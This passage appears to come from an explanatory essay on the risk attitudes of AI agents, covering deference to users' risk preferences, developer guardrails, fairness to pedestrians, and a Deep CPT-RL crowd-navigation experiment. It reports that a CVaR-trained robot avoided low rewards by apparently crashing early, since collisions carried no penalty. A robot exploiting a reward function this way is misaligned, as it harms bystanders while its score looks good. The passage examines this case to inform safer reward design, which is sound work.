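Copying a cautious owner doesn't necessarily protect pedestrians either. Suppose that waiting in the corridor carries a 0.1% chance of a missed delivery, which the owner considers as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. Squeezing past carries a 2% chance of a bump, which the owner considers only as bad as losing 60 seconds. The expected losses are 1.0 seconds for waiting and 1.2 seconds for squeezing past, so a risk-neutral robot waits. With the 1992 weights, the losses before loss aversion are 8.4 and 3.7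 seconds, so a robot that copies the owner puts the pedestrian at risk by squeezing past, because the owner's fear of a missed delivery is exaggerated. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar case in which a self-driving car speeds because its passenger is very averse to being late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore discuss *deference with guardrails*, in which an agent copies its user's risk attitude only within limits that the developer sets. The maker of a delivery robot could let the owner decide how to trade delay against cost, and set a separate limit on the chance of hitting anyone. The choice of limit involves fairness as well as total harm, because a pedestrian who never orders a delivery may get no advantage from the robot. They quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking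 that works to that person's advantage.

Expected utility can miss this kind of unfairness. Thoma describes a case where one of two people must be harmed, and the harm would be equally bad for either. Tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing the victim, but the expected harm is the same. Similarly, a robot that always takes its shortcuts past the same hospital ward could have the same expected number of bumps as one that varies its route.

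### Robots trained to maximise CPT value

Engineers sometimes choose a CPT objective for a practical reason, not to defer to anyone's risk attitude. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) argue in *Deep CPT-RL* that robots could be safer if they attended to rare events and context as people do, though they allow that imitating people may be only a step towards something better.

The idea was tested on a robot moving through a simulated crowd. The robot earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost a little at every time step. A collision ended the run but carried no penalty of its own. The pedestrians couldn't see the robot, which made collisions hard to avoid.

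Markowitz and colleagues first trained a neural network to maximise expected reward. They then froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer for one of three objectives: the average reward of a run, its CPT value, or its CVaR over the worst 25% of runs. To retrain it, they repeatedly tried random changes to the layer's weights and moved towards those that improved the objective, because the usual exact gradients aren't available for CPT values.

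Each robot made 5,000 test runs with 10 pedestrians, as in training, and 5,000 with 11 to 15. Each cell gives the results in that order. The third column shows the reward that 1% of runs fell below.

| Objective | Average reward | Reward at the worst 1% | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.418 / 0.358 | −0.172 / −0.066 | 29.4% / 18.8% |
| CPT value | 0.432 / 0.375 | −0.085 / −0.123 | 34.3% / 24.0% |
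| CVaR, worst 25% | 0.262 / 0.239 | −0.029 / −0.020 | 2.8% / 1.8% |

The CPT robot moved more slowly towards the goal than the robot trained on average reward, but reached it more often. With 10 pedestrians, its worst runs were also less bad. In the denser crowds, however, its reward at the worst 1% was lower than the other robot's.

The CPT robot also earned a higher average reward than the robot trained to maximise average reward. This could not happen with perfect optimisation, so the second stage must have failed to find the best policy for the average-reward robot. Some of the CPT robot's advantage may therefore come from easier training rather than a better attitude to risk.

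The CVaR robot had the best worst-case rewards but almost never reached the goal. Its runs were also the shortest on average, so most of them probably ended in collisions. The reward function did not penalize collisions, so the lowest rewards went to long runs that made little progress, and a robot could avoid such low rewards by crashing early. A risk-averse objective therefore protects pedestrians only if the reward function penalizes harm to them.

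These results provide little evidence on whether to copy a person's probability weights. Markowitz and colleagues attribute the CPT robot's behaviour mainly to the shape of the gain-loss function near the reference point, and think that probability weighting may have played a small role. The CPT robot was more deliberate than the robot trained on average reward, but its caution came from its designers, who used no data from people and set the reference point themselves, at half the distance to the goal with an allowance for time.
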